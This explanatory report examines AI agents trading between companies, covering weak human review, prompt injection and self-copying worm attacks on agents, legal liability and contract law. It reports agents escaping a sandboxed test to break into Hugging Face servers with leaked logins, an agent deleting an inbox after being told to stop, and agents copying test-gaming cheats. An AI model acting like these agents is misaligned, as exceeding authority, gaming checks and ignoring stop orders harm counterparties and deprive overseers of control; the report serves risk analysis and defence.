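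**Limits set in advance.** People could also keep control by writing rules before the agent starts. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested this with 113 people who didn't work in software. Each supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass. One group was asked to approve each action. A second group saw only the actions a model picked out. A third group first wrote rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each.

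| | Approve everything | Model selects | Own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Total time per person, including writing rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |
| Unrequested actions blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Unrequested actions approved when the user was asked | 40% | 46% | 67% |

The people who wrote their own rules had the weakest protection. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed the decision until an action came up, and then approved two thirds of the unrequested actions. Perhaps they trusted an action more because it had already passed through one of their own rules, but the experiment can't confirm this. It used no real money, and the groups weren't fully random because Yan assigned some later participants only to the rules group.

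Firm rules, set in advance to "allow" or "never", blocked 31 of the 46 unrequested actions they applied to, while users who were asked blocked only 66 of 199. The people who chose "never" may have been more cautious to begin with. But the result suggests that a limit protects a company mainly when it is enforced automatically, as a $200,000 ceiling in the payment software is, and much less when it leaves the decision to a busy person.

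Spot checks work well against common faults. Suppose the company with 200 agents has someone read 24 randomly chosen deals an hour, in addition to the ones its filter selects. If a faulty instruction has spoiled 10% of deals, the chance that none of the 24 is affected is 0.9²⁴, or about 8%. The reviewer will very probably find the fault within the first hour, and the company can then correct the instruction.

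The sample is less useful for catching rare faults. It covers about 2% of the deals, so it will include only about one in fifty of the bad deals that the filter missed. If the filter misses 1.2 bad deals an hour, the reviewer would see one roughly every 42 hours of trading. The other 49 would stand, and Harlow might have shipped the goods for the fiftieth before the reviewer read it.

Limits and samples let a company cap its largest loss, find widespread faults and stop the next deal, but the company no longer judges each deal before it becomes binding. A limit covers only the problems that someone thought of. If the buyer's agent pays $5,000 per server when it could have paid $4,500, it stays within its limit, the filter flags nothing, and the company may never notice. Many people in Project Deal similarly didn't notice what a weaker agent had cost them.

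Automated checks have most trouble judging whether the user agreed to an action, which the user could easily answer. Anthropic's check missed 17% of 52 real cases in which a coding agent had exceeded what its user had authorised. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check had identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. For example, a user had asked the agent to tidy up a code change, and the check treated this as permission to overwrite the project's history. Anthropic says the check should not replace careful human review where the stakes are high.

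How much protection a company loses by replacing its reviewers with limits and samples therefore depends on how carefully they worked. The loss is real if they read every deal with care, but an automated check may well protect the company better than reviewers who approved 97% of requests by reflex. Anthropic found some support for this in coding sessions that its safety system had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. However, users had chosen the mode themselves, and flagged sessions aren't typical.

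### People who are absent and people who make no difference

Some systems leave people out by design, as Project Deal did. Since 14 August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans have started in auto mode, which relies on an automated check instead of asking the user to approve actions. In October, Anthropic announced the same default for most of its other Claude apps. If the check blocks three actions in a row, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. When it runs as a background program, there is no user to ask, so it shuts down instead.

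In other cases a person is present but makes no difference to the result. Yan describes a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting messages from the researcher's inbox without confirming, and carried on when told to stop. Reid and colleagues describe four agents that spent four days in 2025 looking for a contact list that one of them had made up. People repeatedly told them it didn't exist, but another agent had created an empty file with the list's name, and the agents treated the file as proof that the list existed. They kept looking until someone ended the search.

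Other examples are the testers who approved a dangerous command, a manager who reads about an order after the goods have left the warehouse, and the reviewer at Harlow who checks ten price rises and correctly finds nothing wrong with any of them.

A company whose reviewers have stopped paying attention may leave its limits loose because it believes someone would catch a bad deal, whereas a company that has removed its reviewers knows that nobody is checking and can tighten its limits to compensate. Reid and colleagues warn that this inattention can go unnoticed long before anything fails. The approval log doesn't show it, because a careful decision and a reflexive click produce the same entry. Anthropic could tell them apart only because it had planted a command that any attentive reviewer should have refused.

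## Security assumptions that fail when no person is in the exchange

Companies designed much of their security for exchanges in which at least one person read the messages. A purchasing manager who got an email from a supplier could tell a quote from an order, query an odd request and refuse to continue on an unfamiliar app, so companies didn't have to build these checks into software. When an agent takes the manager's place, the checks don't happen unless software makes them.

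### A message is information, not a command

Well-built software keeps the instructions it follows separate from the data it works on. A database can search for whatever name a customer types without treating the name as part of the search command. People make the same distinction without effort, because they read a supplier's email as a message from someone with different interests.

A language model does not separate instructions from data. Its principal's instructions, the supplier's messages and any documents it opens all reach it as text, and it predicts what should come next. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), therefore calls these models "inherently confusable" and advises organisations to reduce the risk and impact of prompt injection rather than expect to eliminate it. According to ITPro's *NCSC issues urgent warning over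 growing AI prompt injection risks*, the agency thinks prompt injection may never have a reliable fix like the one for SQL injection, the database version of the attack.

When agents deal with each other, an attack can arrive in the routine messages and documents of a deal. In the MIT competition, the planted commands came from the opposing negotiator. A command can also appear in a delivery schedule that Harlow's agent sends, and Harlow may not have written it, because its agent could have copied it from a carrier's document.

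Models have become much better at resisting prompt injection. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of attacks delivered directly in chat, but on 3.77% of those delivered through tools and outside content. The higher rate matters more here because nearly everything an agent learns about a counterparty comes from outside.

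Repeated attempts also help the attacker. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes figures showing that attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 3.1% of the time with a single attempt and 20.0% of the time with 15. For Claude Opus 5, the rate with 15 attempts was 2.0%. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection* adds that no attack on Opus 5 as a browser agent succeeded in 129 scenarios, although a true success rate of 2% would still produce that result about 7% of the time. A supplier's agent that negotiates for three weeks can make far more than 15 attempts, whereas a human buyer would probably stop replying after the second strange request.

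People are already planting instructions where AI agents will read them. Moltbook, launched in January 2026, is a social network whose members are AI agents. Riegler and Gautam (2026), in *Risk Assessment Report Moltbook Platform & Moltbot Ecosystem*, analysed 19,802 posts and 2,812 comments from about 72 hours at the end of that month. They found that 506 of the posts (2.6%) contained instructions meant to manipulate the agents that read them. Many asked for small favours, such as an upvote or a new follower. One account wrote 60 of the 506 posts, nearly all of them identical. Another account wrote 17 of the 28 comments that contained commands for the platform's programming interface.

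Riegler and Gautam describe these techniques as effective, but they counted attempts and didn't measure how many agents obeyed. Their count is evidence that a few accounts can expose many agents to injection with almost no effort. Vetting posts would not have been enough to protect the agents reading them. Reid and colleagues cite a separate disclosure that the platform let anyone edit an existing post without logging in, so someone could make a post malicious after it had been checked.

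### A bad message stops with its reader

Someone who falls for a fraudulent email may lose money, but seldom sends the email on to every business contact. An agent can do that if text planted in a message tells it to. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Lessons from Moltbook* explains that networks of agents are exposed to this because one agent's output is the next one's input.

Whether an instruction spreads depends on how many agents each victim contacts as well as on how often the attack works. If a compromised agent passes the instruction to *c* others and a share *p* of them obey, it produces on average

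*R* = *c* × *p*

new victims. Suppose 2% obey. An agent that contacts 30 others produces 0.6 new victims, and the spread soon dies out. One that contacts 100 others produces 2, so the number of new victims doubles with each step until the instruction starts to reach agents it has already compromised. A low success rate therefore protects a single buyer better than it protects a busy marketplace.

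In *AgentWorm*, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) built a self-copying attack and tested it on OpenClaw agents in an isolated network. A single message could make an agent save the attacker's text in its own settings, follow it at every restart and pass it to agents it met later. Across 2,250 trials with five models, 63% of attacks succeeded, and some chains reached five agents in a row. The chains weakened mainly because models reworded the text as they passed it on. OpenClaw's own sandbox, which seals an agent off from the rest of the computer, stopped the attack completely, but none of the public configurations the researchers examined had the decisive controls switched on.

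If such an attack crossed between companies, each would see only a minor oddity. Reid and colleagues' examples are an unexpected request to a website and a strangely worded action by another firm's agent. As with parallel price rises, no company could recognise the pattern from its own logs alone.

Agents can also spread ideas by open persuasion, without hidden commands. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) gave one of six coding agents a belief and the aim of spreading it, then checked whether the other agents' memory files contained text promoting it. A message about AI supremacy spread among agents running Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek V3.2, but not among those running GPT-5.4 or Claude Sonnet 4.6. Harmless ideas spread more easily. Claude Haiku 4.5 agents resisted AI supremacy but began advocating for whales, and one group invented an acoustic preservation project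 when it was supposed to be coding.

When the first agent could message only one colleague, the idea seldom spread beyond that colleague. This is somewhat reassuring for companies, which usually have only a few agents that outsiders can reach. A short warning in the agents' instructions also made them almost completely immune. Papadopoulos and colleagues call the danger "real but currently limited". A commercial message might be harder to resist than a political one, though, because a claim like "suppliers now expect payment in advance" sounds harmless.

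The spread of claims between agents also makes agreement between sources less useful as evidence. If three suppliers mention a chip shortage, a purchasing manager may take it as confirmed, and may phone one of them to ask where the news came from. Three suppliers' agents could all be repeating one post, and agents very rarely check each other's claims against a source. *Human Society-Inspired Approaches to Agentic AI Security* (2026) recommends treating a claim that several agents repeat without independent checks as a warning sign, not as proof.

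### A known identity implies acceptable conduct

A supplier usually checks requests less closely once it recognises the customer's login. This is reasonable if a person is using the login, because employees mostly know what their company would allow and could lose their jobs or reputations by ignoring it. Reid and colleagues point out that an agent knows an organisation's standards of conduct only if someone supplies them, and faces no real consequences for breaking them.

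An agent can therefore misbehave under its genuine identity. If an attacker has altered its settings, as in the OpenClaw experiment, the agent still has its own login, signing key and permissions. Harlow would receive correctly signed messages from the right company's agent, so every identity check would pass. Even without an attacker, an agent can act against its principal's wishes, as agents in the Salesforce study did when they leaked secrets.

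An agent's good record offers less protection than a person's would. Reid and colleagues describe a strategy called last-mile betrayal, in which an agent builds up trust over many dealings and defects when the stakes are highest. Harlow might ship ten small orders on credit and be paid for each, then lose the payment for an eleventh that is fifty times larger. People do this too, but a fraudster who spends a year building a false reputation loses that year if the plan fails, whereas an agent's operator can run hundreds of such relationships at once.

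Companies could summarise an agent's record in a score and share it with each other. *Protecting the System, Stranding the User* (2026) argues that a bare trust score is worse than no score if the recipient accepts it uncritically in a different setting. An agent that scored 98 out of 100 for paying on time might still disclose a supplier's confidential stock levels.

*A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) concludes that knowing an agent's identity doesn't prevent misuse when the limits on its actions are weak. It notes that researchers have tested most identity systems for agents in pilots, not against determined attackers over a long period. The argument that identity is not enough is strong, but there is little evidence about how often identified business agents have cheated real counterparties.

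### The set of connections is fixed in advance

In most companies, setting up a new connection to an outside system is a project. Someone requests it, an engineer builds it, and the security team decides what to log and block. Several people therefore have a chance to object, and the company knows where its data can go.

A general-purpose agent can add a connection during a task. A counterparty may send it a link to follow or suggest that they continue through another service. If the agent agrees, the conversation moves to a channel that the agent's owner does not watch. Reid and colleagues call this substrate escape. They describe a demonstration by the security company Zenity Labs, which used prompt injection to get an agent to set up a new chat connection and take messages from a bot that Zenity controlled.

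When agents finish a deal outside the marketplace where they met, the company loses the marketplace's protections as well as a record of the conversation. Suppose the buyer's agent and Harlow's agent meet on a marketplace that filters messages for planted instructions, requires a cooling-off period and settles disputes. If they finish the deal elsewhere, the marketplace no longer filters their messages and may refuse to hear a complaint. The buyer's log would show that talks broke off on Tuesday and an order appeared on Thursday. The company would still believe that its agent was working under shared rules, when it had moved into an open environment.

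A suggestion to move the conversation to another channel can be honest, for instance if a file is too large for the usual one. A purchasing manager might also accept it, but would know that the conversation had moved and could copy in a colleague. An agent has to recognise that the change needs permission, but it may treat it as only a practical step towards finishing its task.

### Refusing a suspicious request does no harm

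Security software normally blocks anything it can't approve. This causes little trouble on a website, because a customer who gets an error message can phone the shop to resolve the problem.

*Protecting the System, Stranding the User* describes an agent partway through an application for which its user has paid a holding deposit. The other side asks for more data than it should need. A security monitor correctly stops the transfer and ends the whole process, so the user loses the deposit and gets a generic error message. A person could have negotiated over the data, asked for a supervisor, or decided to hand it over rather than lose the money.

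The same could happen to the server order. If Harlow asks for the buyer's full accounts as a credit check, a manager would probably offer a bank reference instead. Software that only allows or blocks the transfer can't make that offer, and if it blocks the transfer on the last day of a fixed-price quote, the buyer could lose the deal.

### Behaviour can be specified and tested before release

A company that buys ordinary software can read the specification, test the software and expect it to keep working as tested. When the specification left something out, people filled the gap. A clerk who received an order for 4,000 servers from a company with thirty employees would phone to check, even if no manual mentioned such an order.

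Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Clawed and Dangerous*, reviewed 50 papers on the security of agents like OpenClaw. They argue that such agents break four assumptions behind conventional security engineering. The last column gives examples from the server purchase.

| Assumption | Why it fails for agents | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Developers can define acceptable behaviour in advance | An agent makes its plan as it goes, from instructions, memory, tool results and text that it finds | Nobody wrote a rule about accepting refurbished servers at a discount |
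| Tests before release can rule out unsafe behaviour | No limited set of tests covers all new inputs and combinations | The agent passed its tests against cooperative suppliers and now meets one that stalls |
| Failure is an exception | Long chains of steps and outside components make partial failure a normal condition | A carrier's tool returns a wrong delivery date |
| Authority passes clearly from one party to the next | Each step can change what the permission means | "We need these soon" turns into an order for express shipping |

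Chen and colleagues suggest that a company treat an agent like a person it only partly trusts, with limited authority and a plan for recovery. They discuss agents in general and say little about dealings between companies. Their sources also limit what they can conclude. Of the 50 papers, 37 were preprints. Eleven papers were on attacks and 12 on defences, but only three were audits and two were on operations, so the evidence covers what can break in a test much better than how deployed agents fail.

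An organisational boundary makes testing harder still. The buyer can test its own agent, but it needs to know how that agent behaves with Harlow's agent, which it can't copy into its test environment. Reid and colleagues suggest that a company test against plausible counterparties that it builds itself, but they concede that the results depend on the company's guesses about how other companies' agents work.

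Even a joint test would go out of date. If the buyer has 20 suppliers and each changes its agent's model or instructions once a month, the buyer's agent will deal with 240 new versions a year. Suppliers don't normally announce such changes. When a supplier replaces a salesperson, by contrast, a buyer who phones notices the new voice.

### Misconduct needs an attacker

Security planners usually start by asking who might attack and why. They consider outsiders and dishonest employees, and assume that a system left alone will follow its rules. When people do the work, colleagues help keep that assumption true, because an employee who sees someone cheat may object or report it, and knows that copying the cheat could have consequences.

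#### Cheating that spread through a team

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested how agents respond when a teammate cheats. Reward hacking means passing an automated check by exploiting a flaw in it instead of doing the work. Each agent got a programming problem with one faulty test that every correct solution failed. The instructions forbade agents to get around the tests and told them to report any task they couldn't complete. An honest agent could report the fault or submit correct code and fail, while a cheating agent wrote code that produced the wrong answer the test expected.

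Vaid ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, counting each working session as one agent. Many agents could open a shared record of their teammates' work, where software marked each submission as accepted or rejected. The results below are for GPT-5.6 Luna, the model used in most of the experiments.

| What the agent saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Nothing from others (working alone) | 7% |
| An empty record, in the first round of a team | 33% |
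| A record with only honest work | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat, marked as accepted | 94% |
| A teammate's cheat, after an AI reviewer had judged it | 34% |

Nobody attacked these agents. The 33% cheating rate resulted from one sentence in the team's instructions, which stated that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. When lone agents got that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents that saw an empty record and did not get the sentence.

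Catching cheats helped less than one would expect. The reviewer in the last row rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but the rejected code stayed in the record, and a third of the agents that saw it still cheated. Vaid suggests that the "accepted" label may work as permission, and that the code shows agents a method that passes when every honest solution fails. Both probably contribute, since the label made a large difference but agents also copied rejected cheats.

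Honest agents could slow the spread of cheating by speaking up early. After a warning in the team chat, 20% of agents cheated if the record had not labelled the cheat, but 82% did if the record had already marked it as accepted. In networks of 256 agents, where each agent saw the work of six neighbours, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

The results depended heavily on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it could see an accepted cheat. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues, 2026) also found that cheating passes between coding agents, even from small open models to stronger commercial ones. But Vaid notes that in that paper's tests, an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did. The Opus 5.5 result therefore doesn't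 settle which developers' models are safer.

#### From teams to separate organisations

These results apply only partly to agents of different companies. The teams shared a task and a record, which companies don't share with each other by default. The buyer's agent can't read Harlow's files, so it wouldn't see how Harlow's agents cut corners or whether anyone accepted the result. The experiments also tested only agents that wrote code and had no opposing interests. Every problem had the same kind of fault, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments.

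The more likely danger is that cheating spreads among one company's agents and harms other companies. Suppose a company runs thirty sales agents that share a record of closed deals. One agent wins an order by promising a delivery date it can't meet, and the sales system marks the deal as a success. The other agents read the record and start promising the same date. Buyers then deal with agents that have learned to make false promises, although nobody at the company wanted this. A marketplace that publishes winning bids could spread a bad practice between companies in a similar way, though nobody has tested either case.

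An agent's memory might carry a habit of cheating into new work, but the evidence is mixed. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat and then got a new problem in the same conversation cheated 70% of the time, compared with 32% for those that started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only written notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. A persistent agent that restarts from its notes may therefore lose much of the habit. In the large networks, no agent cheated on the second problem.

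#### The Hugging Face incident

Agents have also entered another organisation's systems without anyone telling them to. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a case from July 2026, when the company was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. Most of the activity came from an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release and that ran with fewer safeguards than public products. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access.

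Some of them got stuck. They found a way to leave notes for each other in an internal service meant for installing software, and to reach the internet through it. On 10 July one agent found logins for Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and datasets, that people had left exposed online. It shared the logins with the others. Over the next few days the agents used them, along with previously unknown software flaws, to run code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtain a limited amount of private data while looking for answers to their test.

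One agent recognised that the plan went beyond its task, and paused. Another then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated this as authorisation and carried on. Some agents refused to take part, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data.

People were present throughout but did not intervene in time. A team at OpenAI had noticed the message board in late May, but the staff who led the response to a related outage in early July did not understand its significance. OpenAI's security alert came on 19 July, nine days after the agents shared the logins. According to OpenAI's first disclosure (2026), Hugging Face's staff and agents detected and stopped the activity on its servers.

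The test conditions made such behaviour much more likely. OpenAI later found that its production instructions and harness could reduce the tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold. And 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on their message board came from a set that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Ordinary business agents work under tighter controls and mostly on easier tasks, but a principal can set an impossible one by accident, for instance by demanding a price that no supplier offers. Hugging Face had no contract with these agents and had not invited them in, so a company can have to deal with other organisations' agents even if its own never deal with outsiders.

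### What ordinary web security still upholds

Most existing protections still work as designed. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Agentic Communication Networks* that today's networks can find the right computer, authenticate a user and enforce access rules. They were not built to determine which agent is acting, for whom, under what authority and for which task.

| Protection | What it still upholds | What it leaves open |
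|---|---|---|
| Encrypted connection | The message came from Harlow's domain, and nobody altered it on the way | Whether it is true, or contains a planted instruction |
| Login or signature | The sender holds a particular account or key | Whether the agent is compromised or has misread its principal |
| Access rules | The account can open only certain files and functions | Whether a permitted action serves the principal |
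| List of allowed connections | The agent can reach only approved services | What the agent does through an approved service |
| Sandbox | The agent's actions stay inside a sealed environment, if the software has no usable flaw | What the agent tells others through permitted messages |

These protections hold whatever a message contains, because ordinary code enforces them. They can still fail in ordinary ways. The agents in the Hugging Face incident got out through software flaws and got in with logins left in public. Patching flaws and withdrawing exposed logins would hinder agents as much as human intruders, though agents that find unknown flaws leave less time to do either. Monitoring also remained useful, as Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, five days before OpenAI publicly disclosed that its models were responsible.

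## Who is responsible when something goes wrong

Suppose Harlow's forty servers reach the data centre on 8 March. The buyer's company expected them by 1 March and wants compensation, but Harlow insists it met the deadline. Nobody at either company took part in the deal, so an investigator can't ask anyone what the agents meant. The records have to show who instructed which agent, what the agents wrote, what each side believed it had agreed to, and who acted first.

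### Two complete logs that don't fit together

Each company could have kept everything its systems recorded, and the investigator might still be stuck.

| Question | Buyer's log | Harlow's log |
|---|---|---|
| Who instructed which agent? | A manager told the purchasing agent to buy forty servers | A customer account placed an order |
| What did the agents write? | All messages since the first enquiry | Messages since the task began |
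| What did each side believe? | The servers will arrive by 1 March | The servers will leave the warehouse by 1 March |
| Who acted first? | The agent accepted at 13:59:50, before the offer expired at 14:00 | The acceptance arrived at 14:00:15, after the offer had expired |

The agents agreed only on "delivery by 1 March", and more logging wouldn't settle which reading of that phrase is right. An earlier message might explain it, but the buyer may have the only copy, because A2A lets Harlow's agent drop messages from before the task began. Harlow could then dispute that the message is genuine.

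The times may conflict only because the two clocks are set differently. If Harlow's clock runs 20 seconds fast, the acceptance took five seconds and arrived in time, but if the clocks agree, it took 25 seconds and arrived late. Timestamps from two systems show which event came first only when the gap between the timestamps is larger than the possible difference between the clocks.

A contract can specify which clock counts, and the agents can also include evidence of the order of their messages in the messages themselves. The buyer's agent would include in its acceptance a fingerprint of Harlow's offer, a short code that software calculates from the text and that changes if anyone alters a letter. The fingerprint shows that the acceptance came after that offer, whatever times the clocks recorded, and that it refers to no other offer, but it doesn't show whether the acceptance met the deadline.

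The investigator also has to connect records that use different reference numbers. Both logs contain the A2A task ID, but Harlow's agent opened a separate task with the carrier, and the bank has its own payment number. Unless the companies use the same order number in all these systems, the investigator has to match the entries by amount and date, which becomes guesswork if the buyer placed two similar orders that week.

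### What a signature proves

A signature on a delivery notice, like one on an Agent Card, ties the words to Harlow's key but doesn't show that they are true, so the servers may still not have arrived. The signature helps in a dispute because Harlow can't easily deny the notice later or claim that it read differently.

A signed log can also be incomplete, because a company could leave out an awkward message before signing the rest. Software can make later deletions visible by putting a fingerprint of each entry into the next one, so that a missing entry breaks the chain. A company with the signing key could still rebuild the chain after a deletion. The two companies could detect this by sending each other their latest fingerprint every day, because a rebuilt chain would no longer match the fingerprint the other company holds. Neither company would have to show the other its log.

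The investigator needs to know what a signed claim was based on to judge whether it is true. A2A doesn't carry enough of this information for a second person to check an answer, according to the Agentic AI Foundation's article on the data company Eon. If an agent reports that tasks succeeded 41,203 times last week, a colleague can't tell which data or definition of success it used. Eon's engineers considered this the biggest gap they found in the protocol, and wrote an extension that sends context about the data with the answer. Harlow's agent could similarly attach the carrier's record to its delivery notice.

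### How a contract forms when nobody reads it

Even perfect records can't settle whether the exchange bound the two companies. That is a legal question, and US law already answers part of it. Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI* notes that every state except New York has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a model statute from 1999. Under the version in the West Virginia Legislature's *§39A-1-14. Automated transaction*, electronic agents can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" their actions or the resulting terms. Similarly, under the federal E-SIGN Act of 2000, a court may not reject a contract solely because electronic agents formed it, as long as their actions are legally attributable to the party being bound.

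UETA's drafters were thinking of simpler software. In one of their examples, a carmaker's computer sends an order when stock falls within set parameters, and the supplier's computer confirms it. They regarded such a program as a tool, and its user as normally responsible for the results. But they also foresaw programs that would learn and act autonomously, and expected courts to interpret the statute accordingly.

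The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted its Model Law on Automated Contracting in July 2024. It covers systems whose output nobody can fully predict as well as those that follow fixed rules. A model law binds nobody until a country enacts it. Under Article 5, a contract isn't invalid solely because no person reviewed the steps that formed it. According to UNCITRAL's guide to the law (2025), a contract can still fail for other reasons. For example, if the supply contract between Harlow and the buyer had required a manager to confirm every order, an order without that confirmation could be invalid.

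These rules remove only the objection that no person was involved. Ordinary contract law still determines whether "could do $4,750 for forty" was an offer and whether "that works for us" accepted it, based on what the messages would have meant to a reasonable reader.

### Whose action it was

Under Article 7 of the Model Law, the companies can agree on how to attribute an automated system's actions. If they haven't, each action is attributed to the person who used the system to perform it. UNCITRAL's guide lists factors for identifying that person, such as who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited. In the server purchase, all three point to the buyer's company, not the developer of the language model. The company might still have a claim against the developer under their contract, which the Model Law doesn't affect.

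An unexpected result doesn't change who an action is attributed to. If the buyer's agent orders 400 servers instead of 40, the order is still the buyer's action, though the buyer may have another defence. Article 10 also prevents a company from excusing a breach of the law solely because it used an automated system.

Air Canada tried a similar excuse in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case decided by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt asked the chatbot on the airline's website about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. The chatbot answered that passengers could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even after travelling. It also linked to a page with the correct policy, which ruled out applications after the trip. Moffatt bought two flights at full price and applied within a week, but got no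 refund.

Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, thought this implied the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". He found that the chatbot was part of the website and that Air Canada was responsible for everything there. He also saw no reason why customers should check one part of the site against another. Moffatt had paid $1,630.36 instead of $979.48 and won the difference of $650.88, plus interest and fees.

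The decision doesn't bind courts elsewhere, and it concerned negligent misrepresentation (careless false information that someone reasonably relies on), not a contract between two agents. A tribunal might expect more checking from a business buyer with its own software than from a grieving passenger.

The case also shows why records matter. Moffatt had a screenshot of the chatbot's answer. Air Canada relied on contract terms it never produced, so that defence failed. It offered no evidence of what the reduced fare would have been, and Rivers inferred that such evidence wouldn't have helped it. A supplier that can't produce its agent's messages could lose a dispute for the same reason.

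### Mistakes made by software

A company that accepts responsibility for its agent's order may still argue that the order was a mistake. Courts are reluctant to cancel a contract over one side's mistake, and usually do so only if the other side knew or should have known about it. This test is hard to apply when both sides used software, as the Singapore Court of Appeal's decision in *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020) shows.

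B2C2 used a program to trade on Quoine's cryptocurrency exchange. In April 2017 a fault at Quoine left the exchange with almost no orders to match. B2C2's programmer had set a fallback price of 10 bitcoin for one ether in case market data ran out. The exchange's software then force-closed other customers' positions and bought ether for them from B2C2 at about that price, roughly 250 times the normal rate of about 0.04 bitcoin. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

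B2C2 won. Fountain Court's *Major judgment in cryptocurrency case handed down by Singapore Court of Appeal* (2020) reports that four of the five judges upheld Quoine's liability for unilaterally reversing the trades. Asia Law Network explains that the programs had worked as designed and that the customers were mistaken about how the platform operated, not about a term of the contracts. The fifth judge, Jonathan Mance, would have cancelled the trades, reasoning that any reasonable trader would have seen at once that something had gone badly wrong.

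A program has no knowledge in the legal sense, so the majority examined what B2C2's programmer knew. According to WongPartnership's *Singapore Court of Appeal Clarifies Application of Unilateral Mistake in Algorithmic Trading*, a court asks whether the programmer knew, or should have known, that only a mistaken party would accept the program's offer, and whether the programmer acted to exploit that. The relevant period runs from the writing of the program until the contract is formed, whereas the trial judge had considered only the time of writing.

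Suppose Harlow's agent leaves out a digit and offers servers at $475 instead of $4,750, and the buyer's agent buys forty. If the buyer's manager had told the agent to accept any price below $5,000, the manager was probably not thinking about errors, and Harlow would have a weak case under this test. Harlow's case would be much stronger if the manager had told the agent to look for pricing errors and accept them quickly.

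A third situation can arise with an agent built on a language model. Nobody told it to exploit errors, but its log contains a line like "this is probably a typo, accept before they correct it". No person knew about the mistake, and the law doesn't treat the agent as a person who can know things. The test in *Quoine* fits programs that always give the same output for the same input, because their programmer decided in advance what they would do. No programmer decided in advance what this agent would do, and the people who trained the model work for another company.

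Harlow might do better under Article 8 of the Model Law, a provision that countries can leave out. It prevents a party from relying on an automated action if the company whose system acted could not reasonably have expected the action, and the other party knew, or should have known, that the company did not expect it. A reasonable buyer would suspect that a 90% discount was an error, whatever the buyer's agent wrote in its log.

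The condition about Harlow's own expectations could cause more trouble. Everyone who uses language models knows that they sometimes make strange mistakes, so the buyer could argue that Harlow should have expected one. If courts accepted that argument, Article 8 would protect almost nobody who uses such a model. UNCITRAL's guide suggests asking a narrower question: whether the company would have refused the contract, or agreed only on fundamentally different terms, if it had known of the action from the start. The negotiators also considered a general rule on how to establish what a party knew or intended when software acted for it, but left the matter to judges.

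### When an agent exceeds its mandate

In law, an agent is a person or company that agrees to act for a principal, owes the principal duties and can be sued. An AI agent has no legal personality and no money of its own. Clubic notes that French law has the same difficulty. Since 1804 the Civil Code has let one person give another the power to act in their name, within set limits, but an AI agent isn't a person. According to the site, Anthropic has considered having users sign a document that sets out their agent's task and rules. The document would be useful evidence of what the user authorised, but the agent still couldn't be a party to it.

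The difference between human and AI agents matters most when an agent exceeds its authority. If a human buyer spends more than their company allowed, the company can refuse the deal unless it gave the supplier reason to believe the buyer had the authority. If the company refuses, the supplier can usually sue the buyer personally for claiming authority they didn't have. An AI agent can't be sued, so the loss falls on one of the two companies.

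Which one depends mostly on what the counterparty could see. The last column of the table gives the probable result under ordinary principles, though national laws differ.

| What happened | Buyer's defence | Harlow's reliance | Probable result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The manager set a private limit of $180,000, and the agent spent $190,000 | The agent exceeded its limit | Harlow never saw the limit, and the price was normal | The buyer has to pay |
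| Harlow received a mandate for at most $200,000 and accepted an order for $230,000 | The agent exceeded its limit | Harlow could have read the limit | The buyer can refuse |
| The agent ordered 400 servers instead of 40, and Harlow knew of no limit | Nobody could have expected the order | Weak if the buyer always orders about forty | Uncertain |
| Harlow's agent planted an instruction that made the buyer's agent pay more | Harlow's side caused the payment | None, since Harlow's side manipulated the agent | The buyer can refuse, if it can prove what happened |

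A signed mandate therefore protects the buyer mainly if the supplier receives it. If a limit exists only in the agent's instructions, the company has a reason to complain to its software provider but a poor defence against Harlow.

Companies that trade regularly can settle these questions in their contract. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) offers draft clauses for this, which are being prepared for the European Law Institute together with UNCITRAL. As of May 2026, the institute had not yet approved the draft. The draft would release a company from an "unexpected outcome", which the parties can define by limits in the contract, by what they could reasonably expect, or by the settings the user gave its agent in line with the contract. If the contract limits each order to 100 servers, the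 parties don't have to argue about whether an order for 400 was reasonable. A definition based on the user's settings is riskier for Harlow, which normally can't see those settings.

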